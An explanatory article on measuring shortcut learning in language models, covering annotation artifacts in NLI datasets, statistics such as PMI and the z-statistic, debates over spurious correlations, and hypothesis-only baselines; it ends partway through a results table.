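# Measuring shortcut learning in language models: dataset statistics and tests of single predictions

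## What is a shortcut, and at what level can it be measured?

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model reaches correct answers through a surface cue that happens to accompany them, without doing the task its designers intended. For example, a language model judging whether two sentences contradict each other may answer "contradiction" whenever the word "nobody" appears. The model scores well as long as most test sentences with "nobody" are contradictions. The survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) gives other names for the behaviour, including "right for wrong reasons" and the Clever Hans effect, which is named after a horse that seemed to solve simple intellectual tasks but was responding to involuntary cues from its handler.

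Researchers look for shortcuts in two ways. They count how often a cue goes with each label across a whole dataset, to find cues that a model could learn to rely on. They also test whether a model relies on a cue in a single prediction, for example by editing the input and watching whether the output changes.

### Natural language inference

Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI). A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (labelled "neutral"). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical premise: "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." This entails the hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock" and contradicts "A woman is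 not taking money for any of her sticks." It leaves open whether the woman is selling the sticks to help provide for her family. Each example in the dataset consists of a premise, a hypothesis and a gold label, which is the label the dataset gives as correct.

That premise comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). It holds 570,152 sentence pairs. About 2,500 crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In the instructions' example, the caption described two dogs running through a field, and the new captions were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch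 a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch", respectively. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more people chose a label, and the gold label was the one that at least three of the five had picked. About 2% of these pairs had no such majority. The pairs that were not relabeled carry the label their writer was given.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the second large dataset, MultiNLI, or MNLI. It has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres of written and spoken American English, including fiction, government documents and telephone conversations. The method was nearly the same as for the first dataset. For each premise, one of 387 workers wrote a sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Williams and colleagues argued that NLI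 isolates language understanding well because its only hard machine-learning problem is working out what sentences mean.

Since every worker wrote one hypothesis per label, the three labels are almost equally common, and a word unrelated to the label should appear with each of them about a third of the time. But the workers knew which label they were writing for, and this affected their choice of words.

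### Artifact, shortcut and reliance

Workers who have to write hundreds of false captions soon find quick ways to do it, such as using negation. Gururangan and colleagues found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. So was "sleeping" in SNLI, since a sleeping person is not doing whatever the caption describes. Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" were associated with entailment, and the workers may have picked these up from the example about the dogs. The researchers called such patterns annotation artifacts. A simple classifier could use them to label about 67% of SNLI correctly without seeing the premises.

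An artifact is a regularity in a dataset that links a feature to a label because of how people made the data, not because of the task. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines this more formally. Let f(x) be 1 if the input x has some feature and 0 if it does not. The feature is an artifact if f(x) correlates with the label in the training distribution but would not do so in an ideal distribution that represents the task one wants a model to learn. No one has that ideal distribution, so researchers have to judge what it would look like, and they disagree. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) treats any correlation between a single word and a label as spurious in a language understanding task, even the one between "amazing" and a positive film review. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations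 in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveys the machine-learning literature and finds that very few papers used a formal causal definition. Authors objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, would not hold on new data, would not be used by a human, or would do social harm if used.

Gururangan and colleagues stress that artifacts do not make any particular example wrong. The hypothesis that the woman is not taking money for her sticks does contradict the premise that she is selling them. The problem is that too many contradictions in the dataset look like that one, so nobody can find an artifact by inspecting a single example.

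Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the standard account of shortcuts in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as real-world use. In their example, a small neural network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three rules get everything right on a test set with the same arrangement, so that test cannot show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the objects, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned to classify by position.

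Geirhos and colleagues distinguish the opportunity for a shortcut, which lies in the data, from the rule a model learns. In NLI, the artifact is the opportunity. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses an artifact and fails where the artifact is absent or reversed. Researchers differ somewhat on where they draw this distinction, and according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field still lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

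Reliance is how much a model's output changes because a given feature is present. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) gives one formal version, "model reliance", which is based on the model's expected loss, its average penalty for wrong predictions. Model reliance is the expected loss after swapping one variable's values between pairs of observations, divided by the original expected loss. The swap ensures that the variable no longer carries information about the answer. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that swapping the values doubles the loss.

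This definition suits a table of numbers better than text. Adding or removing "nobody" changes a sentence's meaning and often the right answer, so even a model that understood the word perfectly would disagree with some of the original labels after the edit. The model is taking a shortcut if it uses the word as a sign of the label regardless of the rest of the input.

### The data, the model and the single prediction

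Pezeshkpour and colleagues separate three claims that people often confuse: that the data contain an artifact, that a model relies on it on average, and that one particular prediction depended on it. Counting words and labels can establish the first claim, but it cannot show that any model uses the artifact, because the count involves no model.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that the word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction in MNLI, which means that the odds of a contradiction are nearly three times as high with the word as without it. They point out that this figure alone is not enough to tell whether BERT, a widely used language model, relies on "never" after training on MNLI. They also tested BERT and its relative RoBERTa, both trained on MNLI, on ten surface features associated with labels in that dataset. They confirmed reliance on nine of the features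 for BERT but only six for RoBERTa.

Similarly, a model's average behaviour may not explain a single prediction. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained a model to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, and took 100 test reviews that each contained a numerical rating, such as "6/10". When they inverted the ratings, so that a 1 became a 9, the predicted label flipped for 34% of the reviews, so the model clearly used the ratings. The label didn't change for the other 66 reviews, so the rating alone doesn't explain why the model called one of them positive. The rating may still have contributed, because the model's probabilities for its original labels also fell.

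### An invented example

A made-up example shows where the claims differ. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 hypotheses containing "nobody", of which 900 are contradictions and 100 are entailments or neutral. Model A reads the premise and the hypothesis and is always right. Model B answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "nobody".

| Invented examples with "nobody" | Model A correct | Model B correct |
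|---|---|---|
| 900 contradictions | 900 | 900 |
| 100 exceptions | 100 | 0 |
| All 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |

The dataset has a strong artifact whichever model one studies, because 90% of the inputs containing the word are contradictions, when about 33% would be normal. The models give identical answers on the 900 contradictions, so accuracy on those inputs cannot distinguish them either. Even a correlation between the word and a model's own answers would be misleading, because model A correctly answers "contradiction" for 90% of the inputs containing the word.

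The 100 exceptions do distinguish the models, because model A gets all of them right and model B gets none. Ravuru and Srivastava use such exceptions as a first screen. They take inputs that contain the cue but whose gold label differs from the cue's usual label, and check whether the model predicts that usual label more often than it does on inputs without the cue. They treat a positive result as provisional, because some other property of those inputs could be responsible.

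Real datasets may contain no exceptions to a shortcut. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues found "Nobody" 52 times in the SNLI hypotheses they counted for *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), and all 52 were contradictions. A researcher then has to create exceptions by editing examples. Given the premise "Two men are playing chess in the park" and the hypothesis "Nobody is in the park", both invented models correctly answer "contradiction". If the researcher changes the premise to "The park is deserted" but keeps the hypothesis, model A switches to "entailment", while model B still answers "contradiction". This is a counterfactual edit, a change to one chosen property of an input to see whether the output changes. It reveals model B's shortcut on an example that the model originally got right.

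The choice of edit can determine whether a test detects a shortcut. Suppose we instead keep the original premise and reword the hypothesis as "The park is empty", which removes the cue but preserves the meaning. If model B reads both sentences properly whenever "nobody" is missing, it will answer "contradiction" again, and the unchanged answer will hide that the word alone determined its first answer.

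A recent definition for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, has the same problem. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) studies, among other cases, prompts that contain a hint to the answer. It classifies written reasoning as shortcut reasoning if the final answer is correct with the hint and wrong without it. This definition rightly applies to single predictions and covers a model that needed the hint, but it excludes a model that copied the hint when it could have solved the problem unaided.

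Real models may also follow different rules on different inputs. A third model might rely only on the word "nobody" when the premise is longer than thirty words, and read both sentences otherwise. If 20 of the 100 exceptions have long premises, it will get those 20 wrong. These errors show that the model relies on the word to some extent, but not which of its 900 correct "contradiction" answers came from the word. Applying a result from the exceptions to the majority assumes that the model treats both alike. That is true of model B by construction, but it needs evidence for a trained model.

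### Who needs which claim

An artifact in the data is a problem for a benchmark whether or not a given model uses it, because a high score no longer shows that a model has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. This is true even though current models can do the task. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports that every large language model it tested scored between 93% and 98% on newly written NLI items without cues, so the models can draw the inferences when they have to. But on much of MNLI, relying on cues can produce a similar score to drawing the inferences, so an MNLI score does not show which one a model did.

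Someone deciding whether to deploy a model needs to know whether it relies on shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. Tests on the original hospitals' scans would not have revealed this problem to a buyer elsewhere.

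A person affected by a single decision needs a narrower test. The same paper discusses an Amazon hiring tool that favoured men and could infer an applicant's gender from the name of a women's college. If such a tool rejects a graduate of one of these colleges, its average bias is a good reason to suspect the decision, but it might have rejected her anyway for lack of experience. To find out, someone would have to test the tool on her application, for instance by changing the college and keeping everything else the same.

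## How do label statistics reveal artifacts, and when is a correlation spurious?

The simplest way to search for artifacts is to start by counting how often each word occurs with each label. Few words in SNLI occur with each label exactly a third of the time. If a word occurs in contradictions 36% of the time, a researcher has to decide whether this could be chance and, if not, whether a model should ignore the correlation. A statistical test can help with only the first question, since many words correlate with a label partly because of their meaning.

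### Pointwise mutual information

Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The fraction equals p(label | word) / p(label), the label's share of the examples containing the word divided by its share of all examples. If the word and the label are independent, the fraction is 1 and the PMI is 0. With three equally common labels, a word that occurs only in contradictions has a fraction of 3 and the maximum PMI, about 1.10 (using natural logarithms).

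These five words had the highest PMI for each label:

| Dataset | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | outdoors, least, instrument, outside, animal | tall, first, competition, sad, favorite | nobody, sleeping, no, tv, cat |
| MNLI | some, yes, something, sometimes, various | also, because, popular, many, most | never, no, nothing, any, none |

Most of these words suggest a quick way of writing hypotheses. For entailment, workers seem to have replaced a specific word such as "guitar" with "instrument", or an exact number with "some" or "at least". For neutral hypotheses, they added a plausible detail that the premise did not mention, such as that someone was tall or sad, or gave a reason with "because". "Cat" probably goes with contradiction because many of the SNLI photos show dogs.

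The words most associated with each label vary with how people make the data. *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian NLI dataset, has one test set written by lay writers and another by experts. In the lay writers' hypotheses, the top three words for contradiction were all negations. In the experts' hypotheses, only one of the top three was, and PMI values were generally lower. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) describes a method that turns questions and their right or wrong answers into statements, so people don't have to write hypotheses for a given label. In 2,000 examples built this way from questions about films, negations were no longer the top words for non-entailment.

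PMI ignores how often a word occurs, so a word that appears only once in the dataset gets the maximum score for whichever label it had. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the raw counts, a correction known as smoothing, to keep such words from filling their lists.

In an invented example, a common word occurs 10,000 times, 36% of them in contradictions, and a rare word occurs 20 times, 80% of them in contradictions. Their raw PMI values are 0.08 and 0.88. Adding 100 to each word's count for each of the three labels gives the common word 3,700 contradictions out of 10,300 and the rare word 116 out of 320. Both proportions are now about 36%, with the rare word barely ahead. The ranking depends on the number the researcher chooses to add. Adding 10 would leave the rare word well ahead, while adding 200 would put the common word first.

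Other scores give more weight to frequency. Local mutual information multiplies the logarithm in PMI by how often the word and the label occur together. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, applied it to pairs of adjacent words in SNLI. The top pair for contradiction was "in the", which occurs 33,127 times, but only 42% of those occurrences are in contradictions. Román Jaimes then replaced the frequency with its logarithm, which put "nobody is" first and raised the number of explicit negations in the top 15 from one to five. The new list looks more like what a researcher expects to find, which is a weak reason to prefer it if the aim is to discover unexpected artifacts. None of these scores has a natural cut-off that separates artifacts from chance associations.

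### Competency problems

Gardner and colleagues derived a cut-off from an assumption about ideal data. They call a task a competency problem if no feature on its own gives any information about the label, so that all the information lies in how features combine. With two labels, p(y | x) should be 0.5 for every feature x, and with three it should be 1/3.

They argue that understanding language means composing many pieces of meaning, each of which says little about the whole. For example, "amazing" can follow "not" or be sarcastic. In real film reviews the word is correlated with praise, which is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews. But the correlation reflects how people tend to write reviews, and a system that depends on it has not shown that it understands them. The researchers admit that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary, and they mostly use single words.

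They then asked what happens when biased people collect data for such a task, and modeled the bias as rejection sampling. A person draws examples, each labeled 0 or 1, from an ideal distribution. If an example contains the feature x and has label 0, the person discards it with probability r and draws again. Otherwise, the person keeps it. In a collection of film reviews, x could be the word "amazing" and label 0 could mean a negative review. Gardner and colleagues use this model because its outcome resembles the biases that researchers have found in datasets, and they do not suggest that people really work this way.

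To find the proportion of label 1 among the collected examples with x, let f be the share of ideal examples that contain x. Half of these have label 1, so a draw yields an example with x and label 1 with probability f/2. With probability fr/2 the person discards the draw and starts again, with the same chance of success as before. If J is the overall probability of ending up with x and label 1, then:

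J = f/2 + (fr/2) × J, so J = f / (2 − fr)

The same reasoning gives the overall probability of ending up with x and either label, which is (2f − fr) / (2 − fr). Dividing the first result by the second gives the proportion:

p(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (2 − r)

The frequency f cancels out, which a count confirms. Of 200 ideal examples with the feature, 100 with each label, the person keeps all 100 with label 1 and 100(1 − r) of those with label 0. The proportion with label 1 is therefore 100 / (200 − 100r) = 1 / (2 − r). It is 0.5 with no rejection, 0.53 if r is 0.1, 0.67 if r is 0.5, and 1 if the person discards every counterexample.

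With three labels, if the person is equally likely to discard the word with either of the other two, the result is 1 / (3 − 2r). A rejection probability of 0.11 is then enough to raise a word from 33% to 36%.

The proportion in an actual dataset will vary around this value. For n examples containing the feature, the variance of a proportion p is p(1 − p)/n. Substituting p = 1 / (2 − r) and 1 − p = (1 − r) / (2 − r) gives:

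variance = (1 − r) / ((2 − r)² n)

The formula printed in *Competency Problems* squares the whole fraction before dividing by n, which appears to be a mistake. When r is 0, it gives 1/(16n), but the variance for a fair coin is 1/(4n), which the paper's own significance test uses.

Only the variance of the proportion depends on n, so collecting more data in the same way brings the proportion closer to 1 / (2 − r), not 0.5. It also makes the bias easier to detect. If r = 0.1, the expected proportion is 0.526. Among 100 examples with the feature, the standard error of an unbiased proportion is 0.05, so a deviation of 0.026 is indistinguishable from chance. Among 10,000 examples, the standard error is 0.005, and the same deviation is more than five standard errors.

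Gardner and colleagues found many fewer detectable artifacts in a random 24% of SNLI's training data than in the full set. The smaller sample was no less biased, since the same people had written it in the same way. The number of detectable artifacts depends partly on the dataset's size, so it shouldn't be used to rank datasets of different sizes.

Adding writers may reduce bias where adding examples does not. If one person avoids "amazing" in negative reviews and another avoids it in positive ones, their biases partly cancel. But writers share many habits, and reading the same instructions can give them the same ideas. Adding writers would not have removed the influence of an example about two dogs that all of them had read.

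### The z-statistic

To test whether a word deviates from the ideal, Gardner and colleagues calculate a z-statistic, which is the number of standard errors between the observed proportion and the expected one:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here p̂ is the observed proportion of the word's occurrences that have the label, p₀ is the proportion expected without an artifact, and n is the number of occurrences. For SNLI, p₀ is 1/3, so the standard error is 0.471/√n.

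The common word from earlier has n = 10,000 and p̂ = 0.36. Its deviation is 0.0267 and its standard error is 0.0047, so its z is about 5.7. The rare word has n = 20 and p̂ = 0.80. Its deviation is much larger (0.467), but so is its standard error (0.105), and its z is about 4.4.

Gardner and colleagues ran this test on about 28,000 words. At a significance level of 0.01, some 280 words would fail by chance even if the whole dataset were unbiased. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests and so keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 1%. A word then needs a z of about 4.96. The common word passes and the rare word doesn't:

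| Invented word | Occurrences | Share in contradictions | PMI | PMI after adding 100 | z-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10,000 | 36% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 5.7 |
| Rare | 20 | 80% | 0.88 | 0.08 | 4.4 |

PMI and the z-statistic rank the two words in opposite order. The rare word's 80% is weaker evidence than the other word's 36% because, among many words, a few occurrences can produce a high percentage by chance. An unbiased word with 20 occurrences would appear in at least 16 contradictions about once in 40,000 cases. If all 28,000 words occurred 20 times and none were biased, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one would look like the rare word. To pass the z-statistic's threshold, a word with 20 occurrences needs at least 18 (90%) in contradictions, while a word with 10,000 needs only 35.7%.

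The formula overstates the evidence for the rare word because it relies on a normal approximation that holds only for large n. This approximation would put the odds at about one in 200,000. Gardner and colleagues also count a word that appears twice in one example as two occurrences. Such occurrences are not independent, and neither are sentences by one worker who reuses a favourite phrase, so the evidence can be somewhat weaker than the z-statistic suggests.

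The two measures also disagree on real data. Román Jaimes counted "nobody has" 340 times in SNLI, always in contradictions, which gives a z of about 26 by the formula above. The pair "in the" occurs in contradictions only 42% of the time, but its z is about 33 because it is almost a hundred times as common. Both values are far beyond the threshold, so chance explains neither. But guessing "contradiction" would always be right for "nobody has" and wrong 58% of the time for "in the". The z-statistic measures the strength of the evidence that a bias exists, and the proportion measures how useful the cue is for guessing.

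Gardner and colleagues found many more artifacts in SNLI than a list based on PMI would include. The words with the highest z for neutral were "for" and "to", and the word with the highest z for entailment was "there". These words are not obvious cues, but they may come from the same habits as the obvious ones, since the neutral caption in the workers' instructions ended with "to catch a stick" and the entailed one began with "There are".

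### Features beyond single words

Features other than individual words, such as length, can also be artifacts. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that workers often made an entailed hypothesis by deleting words from the premise. The premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailment examples, but in only 0.2% of the others.

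To find such features without listing them in advance, Ravuru and Srivastava gave a language model training examples without their labels and asked it to propose surface patterns. The model wrote each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any input, for example by checking whether the hypothesis contains a negation. For every pattern and label, they then counted the examples that had both, only the pattern, only the label, or neither.

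The researchers calculated an odds ratio from these four counts. Like PMI, the odds ratio ignores frequency, and it would be about 8 for the rare invented word and 1.1 for the common one. They therefore also applied Fisher's exact test, which remains valid for small counts and gives the probability of an association at least this strong if the pattern and the label were independent.

They corrected for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is less strict than Bonferroni. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains that Bonferroni limits the probability of any false positive, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. To apply Benjamini–Hochberg, a researcher sorts the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest and finds the last position k at which the p-value is at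 most k/m times the significance level. Every result up to that position passes.

The correction can still overturn a result. *Statistically significant detection of semantic shifts using contextual word embeddings* (2021) tested whether 97 words had changed their meaning in a Liverpool FC dataset. The p-value for "shovel" was 0.0212, below the usual 0.05 threshold, but it rose to 0.0605 after the correction, and the researchers attributed the apparent change to chance. A few false positives are acceptable in a search for candidates, because a later test on a model can eliminate the false ones.

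Ravuru and Srivastava used 5,000 MNLI examples and kept only associations that reappeared in held-out data. They also dropped patterns that predicted the label poorly and patterns that covered so many of a label's examples that the pattern might be part of the label's definition. Ten patterns remained, including three forms of word overlap for entailment, negation for contradiction and a pattern in hypothesis length for neutral.

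But a feature that passes a statistical test is an artifact only if it is also irrelevant to the competency being tested, according to *Judging by the Cover* (2026), an audit of truthfulness benchmarks. Gardner and colleagues also tested pairs of verbs and prepositions in a task where a system has to decide which word a phrase belongs to. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" belongs to "ate", while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" belongs to "spaghetti". The pair "have" and "of" almost always had the same answer, because a phrase with "of" belongs to "have" only in archaic or unusual English. The researchers do not count this correlation as an artifact because it is a fact of grammar.

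In two collections of film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava found words with average odds ratios of about 5. They consider these correlations legitimate because reviewers use such words to express the sentiment that the task measures. Gardner and colleagues would call the same correlations spurious.

### Eisenstein's pizza grammar

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) argues that label statistics alone cannot identify spurious correlations. He builds a small grammar that generates reviews such as "The pizza was delicious", each with a subject, a linking verb that may be negated, and an adjective. The linking verb and the adjective determine whether the review is positive, and the subject has no effect.

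Suppose reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi. In the grammar, a number α between −1 and 1 sets the strength of this preference. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the two other combinations each have probability (1 − α)/4. If α is 0.6, then 80% of pizza reviews are positive, and any of the measures above would flag the word "pizza" in a large enough sample. The word is informative about the label even though replacing it with "sushi" never changes the label of any review in the grammar. For example, "The pizza was delicious" remains positive after the replacement.

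Words can also determine a label together when none of them is informative individually. Suppose 100 reviews are split equally among four forms: "was great" and "wasn't disappointing", which are positive, and "was disappointing" and "wasn't great", which are negative. Each of the four words appears in 25 positive and 25 negative reviews, so its PMI and z-statistic are both 0. Yet changing "was" to "wasn't", or swapping one adjective for the other, always reverses the label.

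This balance exists only if half of all reviews contain a negation. If reviewers use a negation in 10% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, 90% of the reviews with "great" are positive. This correlation arises without anyone being biased, so Eisenstein thinks Gardner and colleagues attribute such correlations too narrowly to bias and priming. Every feature in his grammar is uninformative only if three separate conditions hold, and a larger grammar would need more. In real language, almost every word will be informative to some degree.

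He suggests concentrating on features that help predict the label even though the correct label doesn't depend on them, such as actors' names in film reviews. These correlations are the least likely to hold in a different dataset. For example, another group of reviewers might well dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as a criticism. To recognise such features, someone has to know which changes to an input should leave its label unchanged, and label counts don't provide that information.

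This is a good objection to defining spuriousness by the z-statistic. It is a weaker objection to using the statistic as a screen, because Eisenstein regards a deviation from independence as necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation. His own criterion is also hard to apply to negation, the best-known artifact. Negation does affect whether a hypothesis contradicts its premise, so "nobody" is not like "pizza". He notes that neither his approach nor Gardner and colleagues' explains why researchers should worry more about a negation than about an adjective like "delicious".

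### Necessary and sufficient features

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, deal with negation by defining two probabilities for a feature. The probability of necessity is the probability that, in an example with both the feature and the label, replacing the feature with something else that fits the sentence would change the correct label. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that, in an example with neither, inserting the feature would produce the label.

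In "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", the director's name is neither necessary nor sufficient for the positive label. Joshi and colleagues call such features irrelevant, and a good model should ignore them. In their negation example, the premise is "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow". The word "not" is necessary for the contradiction label, because without it the contradiction disappears. It isn't sufficient, because adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis doesn't generally make it contradict its premise. Even an ideal reader has to use such a word, but it would be a mistake to use it without the rest of the input.

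They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. By this standard, both the director's name and "not" are spurious, and they concede that nearly every feature of language would be, because context can alter the effect of almost any word. The more useful distinction is between features with low and high necessity. A correlation can also have two sources. In NLI data, "not" goes with contradiction both because it reverses meanings and because workers often negated the premise, and a label count combines the two effects.

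The same word can be necessary in one example and irrelevant in another. Given the premise "The woman was happy", the hypothesis "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'" is a contradiction with or without "not", because she is angry. A film title usually has no bearing on a review's sentiment, but it does in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". Joshi and colleagues therefore define both probabilities for each example, then average them over examples to describe the feature in general. A language model can supply the replacement words, but a person still has to check the altered examples and judge their correct labels.

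The distinction predicts what happens when researchers remove a correlation from the training data. Joshi and colleagues tested this on MNLI with an irrelevant feature (two exclamation marks added to some hypotheses) and a necessary one (word overlap). They split the examples by whether the feature was present, made the three labels equally common within each group, trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on the other. The choice of training group made little difference for the exclamation marks but a large difference for word overlap. Models trained on high-overlap examples did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, although overlap had given no information about the label during training.

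Joshi and colleagues suggest that high-overlap and low-overlap examples require different knowledge. A high-overlap example may only require knowing that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while a low-overlap example may require knowing that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place. Balancing the labels did not make up for knowledge missing from the training data. In a related experiment, the researchers erased each feature from the model's internal representation. Erasing the exclamation-mark feature had little effect on accuracy, but erasing word overlap greatly reduced accuracy on high-overlap examples that were not entailments.

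Reliance on a necessary feature is also hard to measure. Testing whether a model treats high overlap as sufficient for entailment requires examples with high overlap and a different label, and these differ from ordinary examples in other ways. RoBERTa-large got 94% of such examples right in MNLI but only 56% in HANS, a test set built to expose this shortcut. HANS also requires models to understand constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passives, so some of the errors may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap.

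### The limits of balancing data

If every correlation between a word and a label is unwanted, one remedy is to balance the dataset so that each word occurs equally often with each label. But balancing one word can unbalance others. Gururangan and colleagues note that deleting all contradictions with "no" would also create a new artifact, because the word would then appear mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses.

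Adding examples has similar difficulties. Román Jaimes took hypotheses containing suspicious word pairs and had a language model rewrite their premises to turn contradictions into entailments and vice versa. For the strongest cues, this reduced the share of examples with the cue's usual label from almost 100% to exactly 50%. But a phrase such as "nobody is", which had occurred only in contradictions, would then be split between contradiction and entailment and would still rule out "neutral". With three labels, an uninformative phrase should occur with each one 33% of the time.

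Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that no amount of balancing can solve the problem of spurious correlations. Their first example is a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so the set meets the standard of a competency problem. A model can still memorise the four phrases without learning what any word does. If it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will get "not very good" wrong. Word pairs can therefore mislead a model as single words can, because context can reverse the meaning of both.

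Balancing pairs of features as well can destroy what the model is supposed to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky's second example is a function of two binary digits that outputs 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same, so neither digit alone helps predict the answer. Balancing the pairs means adding a copy of each input with the opposite answer, which leaves nothing to learn. In general, if the longest text in a dataset has n features, balancing every combination of up to n features removes all information about the label. They leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing would remove the spurious correlations and keep the useful ones.

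Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that such a point would be desirable. Readers rely on default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. The default is sometimes wrong, but without it a model would have no basis for judging how someone felt when the text leaves this open. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they want models to unlearn. They also accept that a model should sometimes decline to answer. They gave RoBERTa-large the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which leaves open whether the surprise was pleasant. The model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence.

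Their argument is stronger for training data than for test data. A model in use may well need defaults, and training on perfectly balanced data could keep it from learning them. For tests, though, Gardner and colleagues want to remove simple cues so that a high score is evidence of understanding. A test set balanced for single words still permits shortcuts based on pairs of words, but it excludes the simplest ones.

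### From a count to a single input

If you know only that an example contains a certain word, you can use that word's label counts to guess the example's label. If an SNLI hypothesis contains "nobody has", "contradiction" is an excellent guess. If it contains the invented common word, the same guess is right 36% of the time, which is hardly better than chance, even though the evidence of bias is overwhelming.

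The count cannot show which examples are responsible for the artifact. The common word occurs in 3,600 contradictions, when about 3,333 would be normal, but no particular 267 of them are the surplus. In the rejection model, every example the person keeps could equally have come from the ideal distribution, and the bias comes from which examples the person discards.

A researcher also can't infer from the count whether the word matters to the label of a particular example. The hypothesis about the angry woman is included in the count of "not" with contradiction, although its label would be the same without the word. In the balanced pizza reviews, "wasn't" appears equally often with each label, yet the label of every review that contains it depends on it.

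A model may not use a correlation, even a very strong one. Ravuru and Srivastava found ten patterns in MNLI, including "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. This pattern's odds ratio for contradiction was 10.01, several times that of "never" alone. But when they edited the pattern out of examples, they could not confirm that either BERT or RoBERTa had relied on it.

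## Does a strong partial-input baseline mean that models ignore the rest of the input?

Word counts measure one feature at a time, but several weak cues in a sentence can together predict the label. Researchers measure their combined effect with a partial-input baseline, a model trained on only part of each input, such as the hypothesis without the premise. If the baseline does better than guessing, that part of the input contains information about the label. A full-input model, which receives both sentences, may not use that information.

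### Training on the hypothesis alone

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the procedure in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. Researchers keep one part of the input and delete the rest from every training and test example. They train a new model from scratch on the reduced data and compare its test accuracy with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label.

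Gururangan and colleagues labeled 67% of SNLI correctly with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and pairs of adjacent words. The majority baseline was 34.3%. On MNLI, the classifier scored 53.9% on the test set with the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on the test set with new genres, against majority baselines of 35.4% and 35.2%.

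Poliak and colleagues trained a neural network that reads the words in order, and tried it on ten NLI datasets:

| Dataset | Origin of the examples | Hypothesis only | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | People wrote a hypothesis for each label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI (development set) | People wrote a hypothesis for each label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SciTail | People labeled ready-made pairs | 66.6% | 60.0% |
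| JOCI | People labeled ready-made pairs | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| ADD-1 | People labeled ready-made pairs | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | People labeled ready-made pairs | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | People labeled ready-made pairs | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| SPR | Converted from another task | 86.6% | 65.4% |
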